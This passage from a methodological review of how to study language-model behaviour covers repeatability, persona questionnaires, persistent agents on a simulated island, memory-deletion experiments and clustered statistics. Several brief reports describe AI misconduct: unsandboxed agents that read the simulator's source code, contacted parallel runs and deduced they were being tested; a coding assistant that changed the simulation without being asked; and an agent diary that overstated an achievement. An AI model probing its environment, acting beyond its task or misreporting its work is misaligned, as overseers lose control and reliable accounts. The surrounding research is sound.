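Measuring a session twice by repeating a question can give a misleading R, because the first answer is in the context when the session answers again. Suppose all sessions have p = 0.7 before they answer, and seeing the first answer makes each session repeat it 95 per cent of the time. Putting 0.95 into the formula gives R ≈ 0.88, although the sessions did not differ until they answered. A model may instead treat the repeated question as a hint that its first answer was wrong and change it, which can push agreement below 58 per cent.

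A session that sticks to its first answer is consistent from the user's point of view, whatever the cause, but this doesn't show that it had the tendency before it gave that answer. To check, researchers can edit the transcript in some copies of the session so that the first answer is the opposite one, and then ask again. If the model follows the edited answer as readily as its own, the transcript explains the consistency.

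Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* how much a shared conversation can matter. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about a specific behaviour, such as how they intended to play a card game, and then a task that measured the behaviour. The task was in the same conversation as the questionnaire in one design and in a new conversation in the other. For each model, they calculated how well the questionnaire answers predicted the behaviour across 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version.

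| Task | Correlation of answers with behaviour, same conversation | Separate conversations | Correlation of behaviour in one design with behaviour in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Giving in to others' opinions (sycophancy) | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

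For sycophancy, the questionnaire predicted behaviour only if it was still in the context. The models gave fairly similar questionnaire answers in both designs (a correlation of 0.59), so the difference was mainly in their behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire influenced the models, which tended to adopt a policy they were asked to assess, although nobody had told them to. For implicit bias, behaviour was almost the same in both designs. The negative correlation there means that models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped answers.

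These figures are averages over models, and the near-zero average for sycophancy is misleading. Three models had correlations of about −0.9 or lower between their behaviour in the two designs, so the others must have been well above zero. A strong negative correlation means that behaviour changed systematically between the designs, whereas random behaviour would give a correlation near zero. None of these correlations measures the repeatability of sessions, because they compare one combination of settings with another. A high value may show that a system prompt has a steady effect, but not that two sessions sharing the prompt behave alike.

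Kocielnik and colleagues then gave the models 30 different personas. In three quarters of the comparisons, the personas made questionnaire answers more consistent from one conversation to the next. They did not restore the link between those answers and behaviour in any model that had lost it, and for honesty the link weakened from 0.53 to 0.38. A researcher who identifies a persona by its self-description may therefore find the same persona in many sessions and still be unable to predict what it will do. The persona could still behave the same way each time, because a self-description can be consistent but inaccurate. Testing this would require repeated behavioural tests of each persona in separate sessions.

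### Differences between models

The evidence for consistent differences is strongest at the level of whole models. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, with 157 items in total, covering subjects such as personality, moral values and attitudes to social dominance. Each model completed the set five times in Chinese and five times in English. They sent each item as a separate request with no history, so no model could copy its earlier answers.

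The models differed on 19 of the 20 traits. Shao and colleagues also trained a program on four of the five runs to recognise a model from its answers, and tested it on the fifth. It identified the right model up to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Using the pattern of unanswered items alone, accuracy was 67 to 78 per cent. The best accuracy was 78 per cent when the program was trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones, and 73 per cent in the other direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most similar pair, but two other models from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Flash and its Lite version, were clearly different.

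Small differences across 157 items can add up to a clear signature, so a model can be recognised accurately even when individual traits are not highly repeatable. The study's main reliability coefficient is an intraclass correlation, another name for repeatability, but its subjects are the questionnaire items. It measures whether the items that a model rates highly in one run also get high ratings in the next, rather than differences between models. Most models will agree with a statement about helping others and reject one about enjoying cruelty in every run, so nine copies of the same model could all have coefficients close to 1. Measuring the repeatability of differences between models would require a separate analysis of each trait, with the models as subjects and the five runs as repeated measurements. The result would describe only these nine models, and a sample with more closely related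 models would probably give a lower figure.

The five runs also cannot show whether individual sessions differ consistently. Each run is a set of 157 separate sessions under one label, and in each session the model answered one item with a number, without reasoning first. In each language, the five sessions that received a given item had the same prompt and no earlier text, so they could differ only by chance or because of the provider.

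The retry rule hides part of that chance variation. If a model refused an item or gave an unusable answer, the software resubmitted the item, up to five attempts in all, and kept the first valid answer. A model that refuses an item half the time would leave it unanswered in only 1 run in 32. The unanswered items are therefore mostly ones the model refuses nearly every time, so the pattern of unanswered items looks steadier than the model's behaviour on a single attempt.

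### Comparing runs with people

Some studies compare the variation across a model's runs with the variation among people, and their conclusions depend on what they count as the subject. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, found that models' questionnaire scores changed more on retesting than people's did, and concluded that models lack a stable personality. They counted wide variation as inconsistency because they treated the model as one subject, but the same variation could be a sign of individuality if each run were a separate subject.

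Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) made the second choice in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions as a goal and tried to guess its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. Nobody told the players which goals to choose. Each run was a single session in which the model could see all its earlier choices.

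Molinaro and colleagues report that people varied widely, while runs of the same model varied little. Their standard deviations support this for only some of the measures.

| Standard deviation of | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes in a final test (share) | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Systematic trials of recipes (number) | 12.22 | 2.64 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 4.36 | 2.64 |
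| Two-ingredient goals (share) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Variety of goals (entropy) | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Same goal as on the turn before (share) | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

People varied more from person to person than the models did from run to run in what they had learned and in how methodically they searched. The study's subject was the choice of goals, and there the result depends on the measure. All five models varied more than people in the share of two-ingredient goals and the variety of goals. But people varied more than every model in the position of their favourite potion, and clearly more than every model except Gemini in how often they repeated a goal or went through all six in turn.

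A large standard deviation does not prove individuality either, because it can come from differences in the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose easy, two-ingredient potions 62 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is almost the largest possible with that average. In most runs it must have chosen them nearly always, and in most of the others almost never. This split probably came from the order of the potions rather than from two kinds of player. In every run, Claude chose the first potion on the list most often, and it repeated its previous turn's choice 93 per cent of the time. The researchers used ten versions of the game with the potions in different orders, so the first potion could have two ingredients in some versions and not in others. If it had two ingredients in six of the ten, a model that always picked the first potion would have an average of 0.60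 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Claude had exactly these figures at temperature zero, where random draws play no part.

Each run and each person played the game only once, so the standard deviations mix lasting differences with luck. Comparing the first and second halves of a run would not separate them, since the model can read its first 72 choices while making the rest. A better retest would fork each run halfway and let both copies finish. If two copies of one run then choose more similarly than two runs with the same list, the runs had already come to differ by the halfway point. Swapping the early choices in the transcripts between runs would test whether those choices caused the difference. For people, the nearest equivalent is a second game on another day, though they may remember how they played the first.

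## Studying one agent that keeps its memory

A person who plays a game again on another day is still the same player, but a language model carries nothing over from one session to the next. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, traces the first memory modules to this problem. These modules help an agent keep track of its work and goals, and they let experimenters follow one subject for days or weeks.

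### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. They called the agent Eko. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring, and platforms of different heights, the tallest of which is the Spire. Eko receives the positions of these objects as text and can walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes, but the instructions do not mention this.

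Thirteen agents started with the same island and the same files, and ran for 30 hours without a task. Each session opened with the word "Begin". Whenever the assistant stopped, the software prompted it to continue with whatever it wanted to do. Every hour, the software ended the session and restored the island, keeping only the agent's folder of files. The folder held a file of knowledge and techniques, a diary, and any programs the agent had written. The next session started with the whole knowledge file and a one-line summary of each diary entry in context. Another file, SOUL.md, described Eko as curious and easily bored.

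Cloos and colleagues introduced the resets because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The resets also help with later experiments, because at the moment of a reset everything the agent will carry forward is in its folder. Copying the folder then copies the agent's whole state, as long as the model stays the same.

The experiment also had to keep the agents from influencing one another. In early runs without a sandbox, some agents read the island's source code or found parallel runs and interacted with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it was testing. In the main study, each agent could reach only its own files and island.

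### How the agents diverged

Cloos and colleagues watched replays and drew up an ethogram that covered building, ground patterns, sport, climbing and experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 then divided the transcripts into spans of at least five minutes and labelled each one. Because the subjects were also Claude Opus 4.7, its labels may have relied too heavily on their descriptions of themselves. For example, an agent that answered each request to continue with a single full stop counted as resting, and agents often described such pauses as deliberate breaks.

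The 13 histories were very different. Eight agents reached the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Five used the rock as a step, and three stacked a column of blocks. Agent 9 climbed the Spire early, spelled its name in cubes, tried bowling and later laid out constellations. Agent 12 never stepped onto a platform. It spent most of its time arranging the cubes into pictures. At the start of a session, it would look through its list of earlier pictures and choose something new, such as an anchor or a sailboat.

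The agents had identical files and an identical island, so these differences must have started with chance, through the random choice of tokens or small differences in timing. The notes then preserved the effects of early accidents. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that a jump lifted it by only about 0.02 metres, and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. Other agents regularly climbed platforms by combining a jump with a move. The agents had instructions to correct any belief that proved false, but agent 12 had discouraged itself from making the attempts that could have corrected this one. Agent 9 also mistakenly recorded that the rock could not be placed, but it later tried again from higher up, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the Spire.

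The note may have kept agent 12 on the ground, but the record shows only that the agent had the note and stayed there. It might have kept drawing without the note. Deleting the note from a copy of the agent's files would test this, but Cloos and colleagues did not try it with agent 12.

An agent's diary is also an unreliable account of what happened. Agent 10 wrote that it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles, and it built a monument to mark this. It then tried fifty cycles and finished in 2.4 seconds, but a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The agent noticed that its program had mostly been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go, and it cancelled the record. A researcher who had only the first diary entry would have wrongly concluded that the agent could juggle.

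Other models did less. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, also for 30 hours. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported making a ground pattern. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, so the assistant may account for part of the difference. In a separate comparison over ten hours, a language model scored Claude agents on four signs of play: inventing rules, repeating activities with variations, make-believe, and holding goals lightly. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on each sign. The scores are sums over episodes, so an agent could score higher just by doing more.

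Five more Opus agents ran without SOUL.md and with a much shorter system prompt. Their range of activities was not clearly different, which suggests that the description of Eko as curious was not the main source of the variety. But a sample of five could easily miss a moderate effect, and these agents still received the memory templates and the requests to continue.

### Testing what the agents had learned

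After the 30 hours, each agent attempted four goals, with one hour and a fresh copy of the island for each. Thirteen agents with the same model and blank memory files attempted the same goals.

| Goal | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
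| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Every agent managed more than 4 blocks |

The twelve cubes are enough for two five-block towers, so a third requires making more cubes with the rock. If experience made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight against two would occur about 4 per cent of the time by Fisher's exact test. This is moderate evidence that experience makes a difference, and the results for two of the other goals are in the same direction. It is also the study's best evidence about experience in general, because it comes from 13 separately acquired histories.

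The notes helped but were not essential. One inexperienced agent built two towers and declared the goal met. It then kept exploring, noticed a new block near the rock, worked out where it had come from, and built five towers within the hour.

These tests provide less evidence about any particular agent, because each agent attempted each goal only once. A low score could reflect a lasting weakness or a temporary lapse.

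### Deleting a memory as a single-case experiment

Researchers in education and medicine have designs for studying one subject at a time. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* (2016) defines a single-case experiment as an intensive study of an individual in which the researcher changes a treatment over several phases and measures behaviour repeatedly in each.

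For example, a teacher might count a pupil's interruptions for five lessons (the baseline, A) and then reward quiet work for five lessons (the intervention, B). If the interruptions fall, the cause may be the reward or a new seating plan that began in the same week. The teacher can withdraw the reward to see whether the interruptions return (the reversal), and then reintroduce it. This ABAB design has three phase changes, and a coincidence would have to happen at all three to mislead the teacher. Swoboda, Kratochwill and Levin (2010) quote a standard that requires at least three attempts to demonstrate the effect. The same standard requires three measurements per phase and recommends five, according to *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*.

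Cloos and colleagues did something similar with three of their agents. They erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's knowledge file and diary, then gave the intact and edited versions five one-hour runs each on all four goals.

| Agent | Erased knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock creates cubes | Towers fell from six to two on average, and the other three scores did not change |
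| 7 | A false belief that towers need throwing because placing is unreliable | The tallest tower became significantly taller |
| 1 | Throwing in mid-jump sends a block much higher | The time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes, but the agent put more objects there |

Agent 1's second result makes sense if it fell back on carrying blocks up and placing them, which is slower for a single block but more reliable.

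Each experiment resembles a plain AB design, with the intact files as the baseline and the edited files as the intervention. Copying the files makes this normally weak design much stronger, for the same reason that forking a session does. All of agent 2's runs began from the same 30 hours of experience, with or without the erased passages, and no run could affect another. A reversal would add little beyond more baseline runs, because putting the passages back recreates the original files. The experimenter should still alternate intact and edited runs in case the provider changes something partway through.

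By contrast, a reversal could fail in an agent that keeps running. If the agent rediscovers the rock technique after the deletion, as the inexperienced agent did within an hour, the two phases no longer differ in whether it has the technique.

A deletion also makes the files shorter and may remove other useful information. General damage to the files is unlikely to explain agent 2's result, since its other scores held up, but deleting an unrelated passage of the same length would check this more directly. Adding the rock technique to an inexperienced agent's files would also test whether the note alone is enough to produce the skill.

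The study had only five runs per version. It used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all ten scores, so even if every edited run scored below every intact one, the two-sided p-value would be 2/252, or about 0.008. The study also made twelve comparisons, so on average about 0.6 of them would fall below 0.05 by chance if no deletion had any effect. But the score that should have changed did change in all three agents, and two of the changes were very large, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

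Cloos and colleagues chose these agents because their files contained something interesting. Agent 7 had also done badly in the first test, and a subject chosen for a bad score will usually do better next time through luck alone. This does not explain the effect of the deletion, because the intact version was also retested and had the same chance to improve.

The selection limits how far the results generalise. They show that a false belief held agent 7 back, but not how often this happens to agents. Cloos and colleagues point out that all five runs test the same memory history. One could measure how much the rock technique helps agents in general by deleting it from the memory of every agent that recorded it, which is nearly all of them.

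Copies can also show how an agent develops. An experimenter could save the folder every five hours and test the copies to find out when each skill appeared.

The Eko agents chose their own experiences, so no two know the same things. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), the experimenters choose the experiences of an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5. Over ten days, it has short conversations that reveal facts about a user without stating them as instructions. One user never has more than about 15 minutes at a time, and once had to leave a plant half repotted. On the last night, the agent gets new tasks, and the test is whether it splits the work into short parts. The study kept a fact only if the model acted on it in fewer than 20 per cent of attempts with an empty memory, so the model's ordinary habits are unlikely to explain a success. Giving many fresh agents the same ten days of conversations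 would also show how much their notes differ despite identical experiences.

### What ends or splits an individual

Agent 2 without the rock technique may no longer be agent 2. An edit does not by itself end an individual, because the agents edited their own knowledge files throughout. But if someone erased everything, agents 2 and 7 would both become identical to the inexperienced agent. The individual is lost somewhere between these extremes, and there is no natural place to draw the line.

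The deletion experiments do not depend on where the line is, because they test what one passage does in one set of files. A study that follows an agent for months does need a rule, and a sensible one is to treat any outside edit as an intervention, keep the files from before and after it, and avoid presenting later behaviour as the agent's undisturbed development.

The tests copied agent 2 forty times, with five intact and five edited runs for each of four goals. As with a thread that splits, no intact copy is more the original than the others. If the intact copies had continued on the island, they would have become separate subjects, but they would still be only one case of what the first 30 hours produced.

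Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could share their discoveries to correct one another's false beliefs. This might well have helped agent 12, but the agents would no longer be independent subjects, because a mistake in one agent's notes could spread to all the others.

The effect of changing the model is harder to judge. The files are plain text, so researchers could run GPT-5.5 with agent 12's folder. If the new agent also stayed on the ground and drew pictures, the behaviour would seem to come from the files, whereas if it behaved like other GPT-5.5 agents, the weights would matter more. Running several folders under two models would separate the two influences. Cloos and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the model and software versions, but this isn't possible in a study that outlasts its model. In that case, researchers should test copies of the agent under both models on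 the day of the change, to distinguish a jump caused by the new weights from anything the agent learns later.

### Case reports on AI systems

Doctors also learn from individual patients without experimenting on them, by publishing case reports. Jeong's *M-CARE* (2026) adapts this practice to AI. Each report has 13 sections, including ones on the model and its instructions, what prompted the investigation, other possible explanations, treatment and follow-up. It also grades the evidence from Level 1 (anecdotes and self-reports) to Level 4 (a controlled experiment that another group has replicated).

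The collection contains 20 cases: eight at Level 1, eleven at Level 2, one at Level 3 and none at Level 4. All eight Level 1 cases are self-reports by one persistent agent, Hazel_OC, on the social platform Moltbook. Jeong acknowledges that it is unclear how much people helped design the agent's observations.

One of these cases is "Clarification Aversion Syndrome". Hazel_OC reported that it had received 312 instructions in 30 days, 76 of them ambiguous, and had never asked a clarifying question. It got 54 per cent of the ambiguous ones right. After it received a rule about asking for clarification, no work had to be redone for ten days, and Jeong concludes that the condition seems easy to treat.

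This is an AB design with no reversal, and the numbers are small. About 35 of the 76 instructions went wrong, and about seven of those (21 per cent) led to rework, which is roughly 2.4 cases every ten days. If these cases occurred independently and at a steady rate, there would be about a 9 per cent chance of seeing none in ten days even without the rule. The rule may have worked, but this result is weak evidence for it even if every figure is accurate.

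The diagnoses also go beyond the evidence. The collection lists "Context Anosognosia" and "Calibration Decay" as separate conditions, yet supports both with the same figure, a half-life of 4.7 turns in the same agent. Jeong accepts that several of Hazel_OC's conditions may be parts of one behavioural profile. According to another case, the agent's standing instructions changed in response to other users' votes, so the agent may have been following different instructions in different weeks of observation. Those votes may also have rewarded dramatic accounts of its failings.

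In another case, Hazel_OC's identity is said to survive resets because it lies in how the model generates text, not in the agent's memory. If that were right, a new agent with the same model and instructions but an empty memory should show the same identity. The identity would then belong to the model under those instructions, and would not distinguish Hazel_OC from other agents that share both.

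The Level 3 case is much better evidence, but it is an ordinary experiment on how a model responds to a prompt, not a study of an individual. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a game in which each player could cooperate or defect, with ten matches per condition. Cooperation fell from about 95 to about 20 per cent when they received competitive instructions.

The format is still worth using, because it makes weak evidence easy to recognise and requires authors to consider other explanations. For persistent agents, reports should also include dated copies of the memory and instruction files. Another team could then run Hazel_OC with and without the clarification rule, instead of relying on the agent's account of itself.

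### When one case is evidence for more than itself

One well-documented case can refute a general claim. Agent 7, for example, shows that an agent's own notes do not always help it. One case can also show that something is possible. Cloos and colleagues did not know that their island allowed the mid-jump throw until agents discovered it, because an AI coding assistant had added the rule to the simulation without being asked.

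A case can support a wider claim if other subjects share the mechanism behind it. All 13 Eko agents run on the same weights and read their notes in the same way, so deleting the rock technique would probably hurt other agents that rely on it. This inference is safer than one from one human patient to another, but it could still fail. For example, an agent might have saved the technique in a program, and the deletions covered only the knowledge file and the diary.

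Claims about how common or how large an effect is need more cases. *The benefits of single-subject research designs and multi-methodological approaches for neuroscience research* says that the results of a single-subject experiment can't be generalised until researchers repeat it with other individuals. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, summarises single-case evidence only when at least five adequate studies, by three teams with no authors in common, cover at least 20 cases in total. M-CARE also has 20 cases, but they come from one research group and mostly describe different conditions.

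Group experiments do not automatically solve this. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* points out that a significant difference between group averages does not show how many subjects the effect occurred in. The individual Eko scores give at least a partial answer, since five of the 13 experienced agents built no more than two towers, and two built shorter towers than any beginner.

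## Analysing repeated answers from the same model

The 13 Eko agents count as 13 subjects, however long their transcripts were, because each had its own history. In many other studies the number of subjects is less obvious. An experimenter can quickly collect 1,000 answers from one model, and statistical software will accept 1,000 as the sample size whether or not that is correct.

### Pseudoreplication

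Suppose an ecologist adds fertiliser to one pond, leaves a second pond alone, and takes fifty water samples from each. The samples can show precisely how much the ponds differ in algae, but not whether the fertiliser caused the difference, because no two ponds are quite the same to begin with. Taking another fifty samples from each wouldn't help, because the experiment would still have only one treated pond and one untreated pond.

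The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this error pseudoreplication in 1984, in a critique of field experiments. It means counting repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they were separate units. Stanley Lazic described the same problem in neuroscience in 2010. A researcher might give a drug to three mice out of six, measure a hundred cells in each mouse, and analyse the results as 600 independent measurements. They are not independent, because the drug was given to whole mice, and cells from the same mouse share its genes, age and cage.

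### Observations, experimental units and the unit of analysis

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three units in language model research. The unit of observation is one answer to one question in one session. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher independently samples or treats. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. If a researcher runs each of 30 models 20 times and averages the runs for each model, the 600 runs give only 30 numbers to analyse.

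The experimental unit depends on the design. According to Lin, it is the model when a study compares several models. When a researcher repeats a questionnaire to see how stable the scores are, the unit is the session, because answers within a session share a history. Lin compares this to a reading experiment in which one person reads 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations but only one participant.

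In a study of how prompts affect one model, Lin treats the prompt condition as the experimental unit, which is a strict standard. Suppose a researcher compares a polite prompt with a rude one. Running a hundred sessions of each gives a good estimate of the difference between those two prompts. But politeness appears in only one wording, and that prompt may also be longer or clearer than the rude one, so a claim about politeness needs many prompts of each kind.

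### Whether separate calls are independent

Researchers usually reach a commercial model through an API, which lets a program send it requests, or calls. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, used such calls to give 38 models an economics exam with 60 graduate-level problems. Each problem had four versions, with and without a "red herring" (an irrelevant passage) and with and without a request to explain the answer. Every model attempted each version five times at temperature zero, for a total of 60 × 4 × 38 × 5 = 45,600 calls. Akimitsu describes each call as independent, with nothing carried over from any other. Lin, by contrast, says that answers from a single model are not independent observations, and that treating them as such makes false positives more likely.

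Repeated answers from the same model can be independent for the purposes of one claim but not another. Two answers are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other, and this depends on what else is known. Suppose half of all models refuse a certain request 90 per cent of the time, and the other half refuse it 10 per cent of the time. If an experimenter already knows that a model refuses 90 per cent of the time, one refusal doesn't help to predict the next answer. If the experimenter has picked a model at random and doesn't know which kind it is, the chance of a refusal is 50 per cent at first. After one refusal, there is a 90 per cent chance that the model is the kind that usually refuses, so the chance of another refusal is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent.

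The calls are therefore independent given the model and the prompt, but not if the claim is about models in general. Suppose the experimenter makes a thousand calls to the randomly chosen model and gets 900 refusals. The usual 95 per cent interval for the refusal rate, 88 to 92 per cent, is valid for that model with that prompt. It is wrong as an estimate for all models, because their true average is 50 per cent. A thousand more calls to the same model would only narrow the interval around a figure near 90 per cent.

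Akimitsu's analysis takes this into account, so the disagreement with Lin is smaller than the description of the calls suggests. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7 points after allowing for correlation among answers to the same problem and among answers from the same model. Treating all 45,402 scored answers as independent would give a standard error of about 0.5 points. For this comparison, they provide only as much precision as about 1,400 independent answers.

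Akimitsu also averaged the five attempts at each version into one number and repeated the analysis. The effect and its standard error barely changed, even though the data had only a fifth as many rows. Repeated attempts give a better estimate of how often a given model solves a given problem, but they do not add problems or models.

Even calls to one model with the same prompt may not be independent. Lin warns about response caching, in which software saves an answer and returns it whenever the same prompt is sent again. A hundred calls could then contain only one random draw. Lin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not cache responses at the time of writing, but a research team's own software might. A provider may also update a model during a study, so alternating between conditions is safer, as with the intact and edited memory files.

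### What a thousand answers are worth

Suppose an experimenter runs 20 sessions of one model. In each session, the model answers 50 yes-or-no questions drawn at random from a large collection, all in a single conversation. Repeatability, the share of variation that lies between sessions, is R = 0.2.

If a single answer has variance σ², two answers from the same session have a covariance of Rσ². The average of m answers from one session then has a variance of

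(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)R).

The first part is the variance that m independent answers would have. The second part is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. Here it is

1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8.

The 1,000 answers therefore carry as much information about the model's average as 1,000 / 10.8 ≈ 93 independent answers. The standard error is √10.8 ≈ 3.3 times the value given by the usual formula. If 60 per cent of the answers are "yes", the usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval from 57 to 63 per cent, but the correct interval runs from about 49 to 71 per cent. This example is not extreme, since Lin cites a warning by Miller (2024) that standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more if researchers ignore clustering.

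The way the experimenter divides the questions among sessions makes a large difference.

| Design | Answers | Design effect | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sessions, 1 question each | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 sessions, 10 questions each | 1,000 | 2.8 | 357 |
| 20 sessions, 50 questions each | 1,000 | 10.8 | 93 |
| 20 sessions, 500 questions each | 10,000 | 100.8 | 99 |

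With 20 sessions and a repeatability of 0.2, an experimenter can never get the equivalent of more than 20 / 0.2 = 100 independent answers, however many questions each session includes. An experimenter interested only in the model's average should therefore ask each question in a new session, as Akimitsu did.

The design effect is the same whatever makes answers from one session similar. Even if they are similar only because the model can see its earlier answers, the later ones still add little new information.

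Ignoring the design effect can also make chance differences look significant. Suppose ten of the 20 sessions first read a story about teamwork and the other ten a story about independence. The first group answers "yes" 65 per cent of the time and the second group 55 per cent. A test that compares 500 answers with 500 others gives p ≈ 0.001. With a repeatability of 0.2, a test that compares ten session averages with ten others would typically give p ≈ 0.34. If the stories had no effect, the first test would still give a significant difference at the 5 per cent level in about 55 per cent of such experiments.

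The same mistake can make a planned study too small. Lin reports that when Bisbee and colleagues (2024) put the variance of a model's answers into a standard sample-size formula, the result was only a fraction of the observations that a study of people would require, because the model's answers varied so little. Lin advises planning around the number of independent units and estimating the variance from a pilot study with the model itself.

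### Choosing an analysis

The simplest remedy is to average the answers within each session and analyse the averages, as in the second test of the stories. This works well when each session received one treatment and the researcher isn't interested in variation within sessions. Lin points out that averaging is mathematically equivalent to a more advanced model when every session contains the same number of answers, though some researchers regard it as a crude substitute. Averaging can't show which questions produced the effect, and it gives a session with five answers as much weight as one with fifty.

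A multilevel model keeps every answer and describes it as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the condition + deviation of the session + deviation of the question + remainder.

The software estimates how much the sessions and the questions each vary, and uses both estimates to calculate the uncertainty of the effect. For yes-or-no answers, the same sum gives the log odds of a "yes". This approach suits studies in which sessions differ in length or every session gets the same questions. If a session includes more than one condition, the statistical model may also need to let the effect of the condition differ between sessions. Lin gives a rough minimum of 20 clusters (groups of related answers, such as sessions or models) for estimating the variation reliably.

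Variation between questions is easy to forget. If all 20 sessions answer the same 50 questions, those questions are also a small sample. Suppose the true rate of "yes" differs between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The choice of questions then contributes a standard error of 20 / √50 ≈ 2.8 points to the overall rate, and running more sessions does not reduce it. This doesn't matter if the experimenter cares only about these 50 questions, but most people who publish such a rate want it to apply to similar questions.

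A researcher who needs only the average effect can fit an ordinary regression and correct its standard errors for clustering, as Akimitsu did with 60 problems and 38 models. With fewer than about 20 clusters, the usual correction tends to leave the standard errors too small, and Lin recommends checking the result with versions of the correction designed for few clusters.

The cluster bootstrap is a useful further check. The software draws 20 sessions at random from the original 20, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the answers from each drawn session, recalculates the result, and repeats this several thousand times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. Drawing individual answers instead of sessions would break up the clusters and repeat the original mistake. The method doesn't solve the problem of having very few clusters, since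 five models can produce only 126 different samples. Akimitsu used a variant on the 60 problems and estimated that the red herring reduced accuracy by between 7.6 and 17.6 percentage points.

When two models or conditions are tested on the same questions, it is usually best to subtract one score from the other for each question and analyse the differences. Suppose two models answer the same 60 questions, and one is 6 percentage points more accurate. Each model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, and the two models' accuracies have a correlation of 0.8 because hard questions tend to be hard for both. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of about 5.5 points for the difference, so the 6 points could easily be chance. The paired analysis gives a standard error of about 2.4 points, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

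Comparing each problem with its own altered version is so effective because problems can vary widely in difficulty. In Akimitsu's exam, without the red herring, the models got the easiest problem right 98.7 per cent of the time and the hardest 0.3 per cent. The paired comparison removed this variation from the estimate. If several questions refer to the same passage of text, however, the differences between their original and altered versions are also related, and the analysis should treat the passage as the cluster.

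### Studies with fewer than five models

Many studies test only three or four models. Lin considers all the methods for clustered data highly unreliable with fewer than five models, and recommends treating comparisons between so few models as descriptions of those models only.

Three models can establish little. Suppose a treatment lowers their accuracy by 5, 12 and 19 percentage points. The average loss is 12 points, but with only three values, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of about 29 points to a gain of about 5. Counting how many models improve or get worse doesn't help much either. If the treatment had no systematic effect, five models would still all change in the same direction in 2 of 32 cases, or about 6 per cent of the time, so even that result falls just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold.

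Testing three models on 500 independently chosen questions still provides good evidence about how those three handle questions of that kind. The report should give a separate estimate and interval for each model, based on the variation between questions. Akimitsu did this for all 38 models and found that 37 were less accurate with the red herring. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 percentage points, well within its margin of error. Akimitsu also warns that some standard errors for the models with no reasoning mode are unreliable, because there were only five such models.

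### Sampling beyond one model

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, advise social scientists to state what they want to generalise to before they interpret a result. A study meant to apply beyond one model and one prompt has to test several models and several prompts.

Prompts are the easiest thing to vary, and often one of the most important. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg (2025) in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. In other studies that Lin reviews, small format changes shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Suppose the rate of some behaviour varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. A study with one wording has a typical error of 10 points however many sessions it runs, but using 25 wordings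 reduces this to 2. The wordings should come from different sources where possible, because 25 wordings written by one person or one model may share a style that real users' prompts lack.

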